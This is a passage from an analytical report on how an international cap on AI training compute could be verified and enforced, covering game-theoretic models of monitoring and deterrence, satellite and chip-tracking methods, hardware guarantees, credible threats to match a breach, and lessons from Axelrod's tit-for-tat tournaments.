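With a 12-month window, the detection rate m has to be at least 0.032 per month, or about one finding every 31 months. At that minimum, the chance of catching a breach in time is 32%. That is enough to deter a breach because a country loses 1.5 if it is caught in time and gains only 0.7 if it isn't.

This level of monitoring makes cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

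Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27. An agreement is worth only C − R = 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, monitoring deters a breach only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring (a race pays 1.0) |
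|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, inspectors could still deter a breach, but the monitoring needed to do so would cost each country more than the agreement is worth to it.

Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, and the agreement can last until month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies because the pause would end on schedule before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the window at the start, so the two countries never reach an agreement. The agreement also depends on how quickly the leader can restart. If that takes two months, support for the agreement ends at month 10.9.

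The two countries can also make the agreement worth more. If the follower matches the leader's safety research and inspectors can confirm that it has, the simulated risk of catastrophe during the pause falls by about a third. When Gan applies the same reduction to the payoffs, C rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

A cap on chips would help more directly. The window for detecting and answering a breach shrinks only because both countries keep adding compute, and a chip cap would prevent that. A limit on training runs alone would not, which is another reason to combine the two, especially for a pause as long as Plan A's five years.

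### When the follower has more compute

The follower in Gan's main example is weak. Its own research progresses only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and the rest of its progress relies on the leader's ideas. A chip-independent rival could have much more compute. The leader's ideas stop helping once the follower has caught up with them, but compute helps until the gap is closed, so a follower with more compute closes the same six-month gap sooner.

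The table gives Gan's results for stronger followers. Its first column converts his figures for research capacity into compute.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Initial progress from the leader's ideas | Catch-up time at the start | Support for an agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
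| 50% | None | 6.0 months | Never begins |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | Never begins |

Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example (12/4.4). Each country would have to pay about 2.3 for an agreement worth 1.5, so an agreement with such a rival would not be viable under the baseline assumptions, even on the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, because the critical window would be 3.45 months. The agreement would last about five months by Gan's formula for a follower that relies only on its own research.

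A country with chip independence can still have less compute than its rival, but the problem starts well before the two sides are equal. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which would put China between the second and third rows. On Gan's other assumptions, support for an agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. The prospects for an agreement then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is a decisive lead, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If a decisive lead takes twelve months of such progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

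The model may also be too pessimistic, because it counts overtaking the paused leader as victory. In one simulation, the weak follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for all 36 months. The follower gets ahead for a while, but the leader restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone counted, the follower would have gained little by cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader would be harder to overtake.

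These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence of how governments see either. The game covers one review block, a single round of decisions at one date. It therefore leaves out the long relationship on which reciprocity normally depends, which could make cooperation easier. It also leaves out false alarms, which could make cooperation harder. The study is a working paper from November 2026 with no sign of journal review. Gan used Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output. The more dependable result is that a fixed inspection schedule becomes less adequate as both sides add chips.

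### What outsiders can see

A state can look for large data centres without its rival's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such sites need unusually large cooling plants for their size. In the study behind this figure, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. One study is not enough to establish the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

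Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the cap. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about four years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three days for a run of 10²⁴. Satellites therefore suit a high cap much better than a low one. With 100,000 chips, the larger run takes about 145 days, slightly more than the 4.4-month window for a follower with equal compute. The other side would have to find the site and respond before the run finished.

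Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public information, drawn from satellite images, building permits and company documents, to identify sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined government could find more. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not always reveal the location. Between hundreds of thousands and a few million chips have no known owner.

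Electricity records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many ordinary businesses draw that much power. These records belong to utilities, so a foreign government would normally need the other side's cooperation to use them.

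All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could not fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. A reciprocal cap therefore has to work even when states cannot be certain they know of every site. Gan's calculation suggests it can, if a state that breaches the cap has enough to lose and a substantial risk of being caught.

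### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell from satellite data whether a known data centre is running a permitted chatbot or training a forbidden model. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse contrast this with nuclear inspections, where enriched uranium is evidence of what a plant has been doing. Computations leave no such physical trace, so inspectors need access to the site or reliable records.

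*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, for example by rerunning some of the declared work on computers both sides trust. The data centre complies if the hours it cannot account for add up to too little compute for a forbidden run.

The lower the cap, the more precisely inspectors must account for chip time. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their time. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full time. Those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, but would need about eight years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for almost every chip-hour at every large site.

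Most of these tools are not ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites. In one scheme, each data centre would install specialised hardware to record what its chips do. A separate data centre, which both sides had examined, would check the records without revealing their contents to either side.

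Governments that wanted a cap before the new hardware was ready would have to rely more on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors with enough physical access can often substitute for immature technology. They could visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras to confirm that none left the building. According to the report, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews should also work well, because they can reveal many kinds of violation. These methods require the rival to open its sites and let its employees talk.

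Other designs would block a forbidden run instead of detecting it. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor that attaches to an AI chip, checks the chip's work and stops anything the agreement forbids. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ammann, who helped propose the design, and Hastings-Woodhouse write that governments could update the rules as AI changed, if enough of the authorised parties approved. Nobody has yet shown that the design can withstand an attack by a well-funded state. If it worked, a treaty would depend less on detecting breaches in time to respond, because many breaches could not begin on chips fitted with the processor.

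### Which checks lapse when the rival makes its own chips

As long as a country imports its AI chips, its suppliers know how many it has bought. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for tracking new chips relies on the small number of companies that make advanced logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines. Inspectors could follow every chip from these companies to a monitored data centre. A rival with its own factories would be outside much of this system.

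| Check | Rival imports its chips | Rival makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers' sales records | Show how many chips it has bought | Lapse |
| Export licences and rules on resale | Limit where the chips may go | Lapse |
| Location or usage controls on chips | The exporter can require them | The rival has to agree to install them |
| Supply of chipmaking machines | Foreign makers can track or stop it | Lapses once the rival builds its own |
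| Inspections of declared data centres | Inspectors can compare chips with sales records | Inspectors can compare them only with the rival's own records |
| Satellites | Find large sites | Find large sites |

Losing the sales records also makes other checks less useful. Inspectors who can track every new chip need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. Without that tracking, they must keep searching, because new chips may reach unknown sites every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, but both of its methods for locating chips depend on control over the supply chain. Physical inspections miss chips that never reached a declared site, and chips can report their location only if the factory built in that ability.

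Inspections inside the rival's factories could replace the suppliers' records. Inspectors would probably know where to go, because Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today. But they would have to count very accurately. Missing 5% of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would leave 44,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough to finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven months. Inspectors would need to count finished chips rather than wafers or memory dies, since outsiders know only roughly how many of those turn out to be usable.

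China could ask for the same access. The chipmaker TSMC makes most American AI chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so an equal rule would put Chinese inspectors, or international ones acting partly for China, inside TSMC's factories there. The Taiwanese government would have strong reasons to refuse. Without that access, China would have to rely on records from Nvidia and TSMC, which it might trust no more than Washington trusts Huawei's.

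### Transparency and security

Better inspections help a state check its rival's compliance, but they also reveal other information about the rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state won't sign an agreement unless it can see enough to trust it, but its rival won't allow access that exposes weaknesses an enemy could use in a war. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

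Daley applies the argument to AI. A missile silo is easy to inspect because it is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. Biological weapons are much harder to inspect, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. A training cluster lies between the two. It is as visible as a factory, but a company may use it for research, commercial products and military work at the same time. An inspector who checks whether a run stayed below the cap could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory trains models.

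Better monitoring does not necessarily solve this. Daley observes that AI which can detect forbidden training runs in monitoring data can also infer other secrets from it, perhaps years later. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first state more afraid to share.

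Technical experts cannot settle how much certainty about compliance is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

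Gan's game leaves out this security loss because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Suppose each country loses secrets worth 0.3 by admitting inspectors, a fifth of what it gains from the agreement. Each will then devote resources to at most 1.2/27 = 0.044 findings a month. The critical window rises to 8.6 months, and support for the agreement ends around month 12 instead of month 18.9, or sooner for a country with more to hide.

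Daley's main answer is "filterability", which means that inspections should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Some methods already work this way on a small scale. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show mathematically that a statement about a training run is true without revealing anything else about the run. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say that such proofs still take too much computation for most uses in AI. A flexHEG instead enforces the rule on the chip itself, so no detailed records have to leave the building. But Daley notes that nobody has shown that filterability can work against a hostile state, and no treaty can control what a country's spies infer from other sources.

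He also wants inspected sites to produce evidence during a training run, and inspectors to have a fast procedure for demanding access when something looks wrong. Both would shorten the delay before a response. But continuous records reveal more than occasional ones, so they make the security problem worse unless the filtering works.

The two governments could start testing these methods before they agree on a cap. Daley's model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Those detection methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would require much shorter cycles of development and testing. American and Chinese experts could begin with parallel exercises that measure what each tool detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The first agreement might only require each side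 to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This would show both governments how long they take to notice an undeclared run, though it would not limit AI.

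## Keeping the threat to match believable

Detecting a breach in time will not deter cheating if the other side would not respond. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of being caught stops a state from cheating only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls what follows detection the fundamental question of arms control compliance.

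Under a reciprocal cap, each government promises to respond to a violation by joining a race. But a government accepts a cap because it fears a race, so its rival may conclude that it won't keep this promise, and break the cap expecting the other side to wait.

### When matching pays

A government that discovers a breach can no longer have C. It can match the breach and get R, or keep waiting and get S. By Gan's Proposition 3, matching is better if and only if

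(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Here p₁ is the chance of catastrophe if one country advances and p₂ the chance if both do. Z is the value of strategic control and χ is the share of it that the government expects from a race. Y is the value of survival without any control, c is the cost of advancing, and d is the cost of pausing.

The benefit of matching is the control that the government recovers by racing, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The downside is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to survival. With Gan's baseline numbers, the benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the downside is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The government gains 0.4 by matching, so its threat to match is believable.

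If a two-sided race is more dangerous and everything else stays the same, the condition becomes 2(1 − p₂) > 0.6 + (p₂ − 0.2), which holds only if p₂ is below about 53%.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | R | Rival's loss if the other side matches (C − R) | Government's gain from matching (R − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
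| 60% | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| 80% | −0.2 | 2.7 | −0.8 |

As a race becomes more dangerous, the threat to start one becomes more frightening but less believable. Above 53%, the payoffs are in the order T > C > S > R. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The driver with a reputation for caution usually has to give way, so the government most afraid of a race has the weakest threat.

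In Gan's simulation of the scenario behind Plan A, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to match becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the two countries can sustain an agreement this way only from then until month 10.4, and they would need something else to hold it together for the first six months.

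Making a race less dangerous doesn't solve the problem either. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that support for the agreement ends at month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, support lasts until month 5.3.

### What the government is afraid of

The 53% figure assumes that a breakout by one country carries only a 20% risk. A government that thinks advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it would put p₁ much higher, so matching would add less to the danger it already faces. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the last term of Gan's condition disappears, and matching is worthwhile at any risk below 70%. The threat is least believable from a government that thinks one careful project would be fairly safe but a hurried contest between two would not be.

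*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a related contrast with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, I the cost of attempting it and D the cost of the war that follows if it fails. A state will strike only if victory is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π.

If an attack has an even chance of success and launching it means a loss of 1, victory has to be worth 102 to justify an attack when war would mean a loss of 100, and 202 when it would mean a loss of 200. Fear of war therefore restrains both sides. In the paper's model of an AI race, the severity of a catastrophe does not affect a player's decision to go ahead, because waiting does not make the catastrophe any less likely. Such a player would readily match a breach, but if it expected its rival to go ahead anyway, fear would not stop it from committing one itself.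 An agreement changes this only if each side believes its own restraint keeps the other from advancing.

### The threat has to work in both directions

A cap binds the leader only if the follower would match the leader's breach. With Gan's baseline risks, a government gains by matching only if it expects to get more than a third of the control from a race. A follower that expected 30% would get a payoff of 0.52 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so the leader could break the cap without starting a race.

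As the follower builds its own chip industry, its expected share of the control rises and its threat to match becomes believable. In this respect, chip independence strengthens a reciprocal cap. But if both sides came to expect the follower to get more than two thirds of the control, the former leader would have no reason to match. In the earlier example, the rival expected five sixths of the control, which would deter a government left with one sixth from responding at all. The threat of a race can restrain such a rival only if the two governments disagree about who would win.

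### A smaller response

Gan allows only two responses, a full race or none. A real government could exceed the cap by less than its rival did. Let f be the extent of the response, from 0 for waiting to 1 for a full race, and suppose that the recovered control, the added cost and the added risk all rise in proportion to f. If a full race carries a 60% chance of catastrophe, the responding government gets

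0.6 + 0.6f − 0.8f²,

which is highest when f is 0.375. The table gives the best response at several levels of risk. Waiting pays the responding government 0.6, and keeping the cap pays the rival 2.5.

| Chance of catastrophe in a full race | Best response (f) | Responding government gets | Rival in breach gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.96 |
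| 80% | 0.17 | 0.63 | 2.47 |

At 60%, a full race is no longer a believable threat, but a partial response still is, and it leaves the rival clearly worse off than if it had kept the cap. At 80%, the rival loses almost nothing. These results assume proportionality. If the winner takes everything, a state that finishes a slow second may recover no control, and its partial response would add risk without any benefit.

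A response that can be stopped is also easier to believe. In a repeated game with a 60% chance of catastrophe in a full race, matching leaves the government 0.2 worse off per period than waiting. If matching briefly brings the rival back under the cap, the government gains 1.9 in every later period, because it gets C instead of S. The objection is therefore most serious when a breakout could be decisive or a race would be hard to stop.

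### Committing in advance

In the game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A government could make a similar commitment by passing a law under which the limits on its own companies lapse automatically when inspectors confirm a breach by the rival, unless the legislature votes to keep them. Companies eager to train larger models would then do so without further orders, and the rival could not count on a frightened president to hold them back. The United States would also not have to wait for a slow vote in Congress before responding.

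Making the response automatic by law is risky because it no longer depends on anyone's judgement. A mistaken finding that the rival had exceeded its cap could start a race that neither government wanted, and if both sides had passed such laws, neither could easily back out. An automatic response is safer if it only raises the allowance by a fixed amount. But a later legislature can repeal the law, so the rival may still doubt the threat.

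### Pressure from voters and companies

Leaders may also respond because they would lose their jobs if they did nothing. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. In Gan's payoffs, it reduces S, the payoff from waiting. If a race carries a 60% chance of catastrophe, any penalty above 0.2 makes matching better than waiting. If the chance is 80%, the penalty has to exceed 0.8, which is more than the payoff from waiting.

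American companies would probably press for permission to respond to a foreign breach, but the public might not. Most Americans in the poll that Roussel and colleagues cite wanted to hold off on superintelligence, and a breach would not necessarily change their minds.

Past arms control disputes also give reason to doubt the threat to match. In the 1980s, Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had been a congressional adviser to the SALT negotiations, complained that the debate over Soviet violations had become a quibble over technical and legal trivia. Wallop wanted a stronger American military, so he had reason to make the response look weak. But a breach of a compute cap would give lawyers at least as much to argue about, from how to count low-precision operations to whether a run was training or inference.

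### Leaving the rival in doubt

Schelling thought that a threat could work even if it was not certain to be carried out. A state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one, and he called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Similarly, if a rival breached a compute cap, a government might lift some limits on its own companies without being sure that it could restrain them later. The rival would have to consider the risk of a race that neither government had fully decided on.

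Suppose a rival is certain that inspectors would find its breach in time. It will keep the cap if it thinks the chance of a matching response is at least

(T − C)/(T − R).

The chance of a race needed to deter the rival is 32% with Gan's baseline payoffs and 25% if a full race carries a 60% chance of catastrophe. It is lower in the second case because greater danger makes a race worse for the rival.

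The worse inspections are, the more likely a rival must think it is that a detected breach would be matched, because the other country has to find the breach before it can respond. At the start of Gan's pause, the most monitoring that the two countries would pay for finds 49% of breaches within the response window. The rival then has to think a matching response to a detected breach is at least 65% likely. After a year the window is shorter, and the required likelihood rises to 84%.

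The rival also has to be unsure whether the other government would race. It cannot know exactly how dangerous that government thinks a race would be, and a new leader may think differently. But to win public support for a cap, a government may have to persuade people that a race could be catastrophic. The more convincingly it makes that case, the less anyone will believe that it would later start a race itself.

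### A reserve for matching

A government must be able to match a breach as well as willing to do so. It needs chips it can switch to training immediately, power to run them, engineers with recent experience of large runs, and code they have tested on those chips. Some of this capacity is lost under a long cap. Researchers who are barred from training frontier models will find other work, and software written for one generation of chips may fail on the next. DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips shows that owning the hardware isn't enough. A slow restart also uses up part of the response window.

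If the cap limits only training runs, the chips that serve customers are an obvious reserve. An owner of 100,000 H100s could interrupt the service and begin a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The owner's engineers could practise legally, because a run on all 100,000 chips would take about seven hours to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

But these preparations would be just as useful for a breach. Suppose each side has 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a given training run in 145 days, and one side takes two months to discover the other's secret run. If it then starts its own, it will finish two months after the other. With 200,000 chips, it could complete the same run in 72 days and finish first. However, it could also carry out a secret run in 72 days, which would give its rival half as long to discover and answer one. The rival would probably enlarge its own reserve, and the two sides could end up racing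 to build chips without either having broken a limit on training.

The treaty could therefore limit the reserves and require both sides to keep them at declared sites. Chips that are switched off and sealed can still be ready for use within days, but inspectors would see if anyone started them. This would make the reserves much more useful for an open response than for a secret breakout.

### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

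Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their draft treaty is dangerous because it lets AI chips continue to exist. A country that ignored the treaty could use them to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If countries dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips under monitoring, so that people can go on using existing AI. They hope that good verification and the political will to enforce the treaty will make up for the shorter warning. Gathering the chips in declared sites also makes them easier for other countries to watch and, if necessary, disable.

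Dismantling removes the reserve a state would use to match a breach, but it also makes a fast response less important. If a breach took six months to discover, the 145-day run on 100,000 existing chips would already be over, but a ten-year rebuilding effort would be only a twentieth of the way through. The other side could then start rebuilding too and would not be far behind.

This works only if both countries also dismantle their factories. At the production rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei could make enough chips to replace 100,000 H100s in about six weeks, or about ten months using only Chinese memory. A rival that makes its own chips could therefore give them up, keep its factories, and rebuild its stock in months rather than a decade. It would also have a head start over a country such as the United States, which relies on factories in Taiwan.

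Dismantling also makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose two states with equal numbers of chips agree to destroy 90% of them, and one secretly keeps an extra 5% of its original stock. It now has 50% more chips than its rival. The same 5% would have mattered far less when both sides had all their chips.

### Which agreement gives the first defector the smallest lead

Hardware could also change how quickly the other side can respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two ways to use flexHEGs, secure processors that check what an AI chip is doing. In a verification-based agreement, the processors report whether each side is following the rules but do not prevent violations. In a ruleset-based agreement, they block forbidden runs, and neither side can change the rules without the other's consent.

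Aarne and Petrie ask which agreement would give the first state to defect the smaller advantage. In their model, the existing balance of power is worth 1 to each side, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. An agreement is stable if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state will defect only if going first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. The agreement should therefore keep the first defector's chance as close to 50% as possible.

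| Arrangement | How a state breaks out | How the other side can match |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that report their use | It starts a forbidden run or hides some chips | It starts its own run at once |
| Chips that refuse forbidden runs | It finds a way around the processors or makes chips without them | It has to unlock its chips first |
| Chips and factories dismantled | It rebuilds in secret | It rebuilds too |

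Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset enforced by processors. Neither side can simply abandon a ruleset, but if one state secretly found a way around the processors, the other side's chips would still obey the rules. Aarne and Petrie would make an exception if breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, but they don't currently consider that plausible.

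Their case is stronger if the rival can make its own chips. As Aarne and Petrie note, such a rival could gradually leave a ruleset by making chips without the processors, although others would have time to react if they noticed. A treaty that used a ruleset would need a way to release the other side's chips after a confirmed breach without the violator's consent. Otherwise, the hardware would prevent the response that the cap relies on.

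Verification has its own danger, which Aarne and Petrie call a compute overhang. Both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use them all for forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this greater danger might make the agreement more stable, since both sides would have more to lose from a race. But they assume in their model that a state always responds to a breach it discovers. This response is also believable in their model, because a state that values defeat no more than catastrophe loses nothing by racing.

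Most governments would probably rather lose to a rival than die. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1, winning 1.5, defeat 0.5 and catastrophe 0. Suppose also that a lone breakout carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and a race carries 50%. A government with a one in four chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe would have an expected value of 0.375 whether it raced or waited. If it minded defeat any less, it would wait, and the overhang would protect the state that broke the agreement.

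### What could support the threat

If a threat to race is not believable, governments can threaten something else. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and, if those failed, let countries disrupt a project to build superintelligence. Sanctions are easier to believe than a race because they carry no risk of losing control of AI. But a chip ban would do less harm to a rival that doesn't depend on foreign chips. Sanctions on such a rival would have to affect its wider trade, which would also hurt the countries that imposed them.

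Countries could also threaten to sabotage or attack the rival's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this kind of deterrence in 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find it promising but expect it to slow AI development, not stop it permanently. They also warn that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Other critics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* include Wildeford and Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work, and Burdette and Demelash of the RAND Corporation, who examine the risks of preventive attack.

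A government that is too afraid of AI to join a race may still be willing to attack a data centre, because a successful attack would reduce the danger it fears. A rival that breaches the cap could therefore be attacked, even if it is right that the government would never match the breach.

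## Answering a breach without ending the agreement

A government willing to match a breach still has to decide how far to go and when to stop. Grim trigger, under which a single reported breach ends the cap for good, deters most strongly, but it ends the cap even if the breach was an accident or never happened. If each side's monitoring wrongly reports a breach in 1% of months, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is about 70%. A lasting cap needs a response that is harsh enough to deter breaches and then lets both sides return to compliance.

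### Axelrod's computer tournaments

The best-known evidence on such responses comes from two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, specialists submitted 14 programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In this report's notation, the payoffs were T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. Two programs would score 600 each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they never did.

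Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport and won with an average score of 504. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full scores. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. The eight differed mainly in how they scored against two less cooperative entries. One of these, Downing, was designed to learn how its opponent responded. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against Downing, but grim trigger scored only 207 because it never cooperated again after an early defection.

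Axelrod published these results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat won again, against 61 other programs and the random one, in a tournament whose entrants did not know how long each match would last. Grim trigger came 52nd, the worst of the 39 programs that never defected first. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) explains that some opponents defected occasionally to test whether it would go unpunished, and grim trigger then defected for the rest of the match, which lowered both programs' scores. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving as soon as the other side cooperated, and being easy to understand.

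In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant won 31%. But the field suited tit-for-tat, because the entrants knew the earlier results, many had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and the programs cooperated on 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead. Without such errors, but in a field of 272 strategies, those trained by machine learning took most of the top places.

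Other work also found that the result depended on the setting. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions of a large modern tournament. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues rearranged the first tournament into preliminary groups and a final, and tit-for-tat won in only 11% of the possible ways to draw the groups.

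Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match. It won the tournaments on total score, by losing no match by much and cooperating well with many opponents. A government under a compute cap has only one main opponent, so it cannot offset a lead it concedes with gains against others. The tournaments are therefore better evidence for prompt retaliation followed by forgiveness than for tit-for-tat itself.

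### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an implementation error, a state does something it did not intend, and both sides can see what happened. With divergent perceptions, the two sides disagree about whether an action was a breach. A company that exceeds the cap by miscounting its operations makes an implementation error. Divergent perceptions would arise if Washington counted the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as training and Beijing did not.

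Either kind of error can trap two tit-for-tat players in alternating breaches. Suppose state B exceeds the cap by mistake in period 1. In period 2, A copies B's breach while B copies A's earlier restraint. In period 3, B breaches and A complies, and the cycle continues. The table also shows the effects of the same mistake under contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, which are discussed further after generous tit-for-tat.

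| Strategy of both states | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | B breaks | A breaks | B breaks | A breaks |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | B breaks | A breaks | Both comply | Both comply |
| Win-stay lose-shift | B breaks | Both break | Both comply | Both comply |

During the alternation, each side averages (T + S)/2, or 1.9 with Gan's payoffs. A second error can restore compliance or turn the alternation into a race. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the players spend a quarter of their time complying, half alternating and a quarter racing. Each then averages

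(C + T + R + S)/4 = (2.5 + 3.2 + 1.0 + 0.6)/4 ≈ 1.83.

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) points out that when errors occur, two tit-for-tat players average the same payoff in the long run as two players choosing at random. Rarer errors delay the decline without changing the long-run average. Molander (1985) likewise found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even when the error rate is arbitrarily low.

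A compute cap could do even worse, because a company is more likely to exceed a limit by accident than to comply by accident. If every error is a mistaken breach, a second error while the states are taking turns breaching starts a race that tit-for-tat never ends, and the average falls towards 1.0.

### How much to forgive

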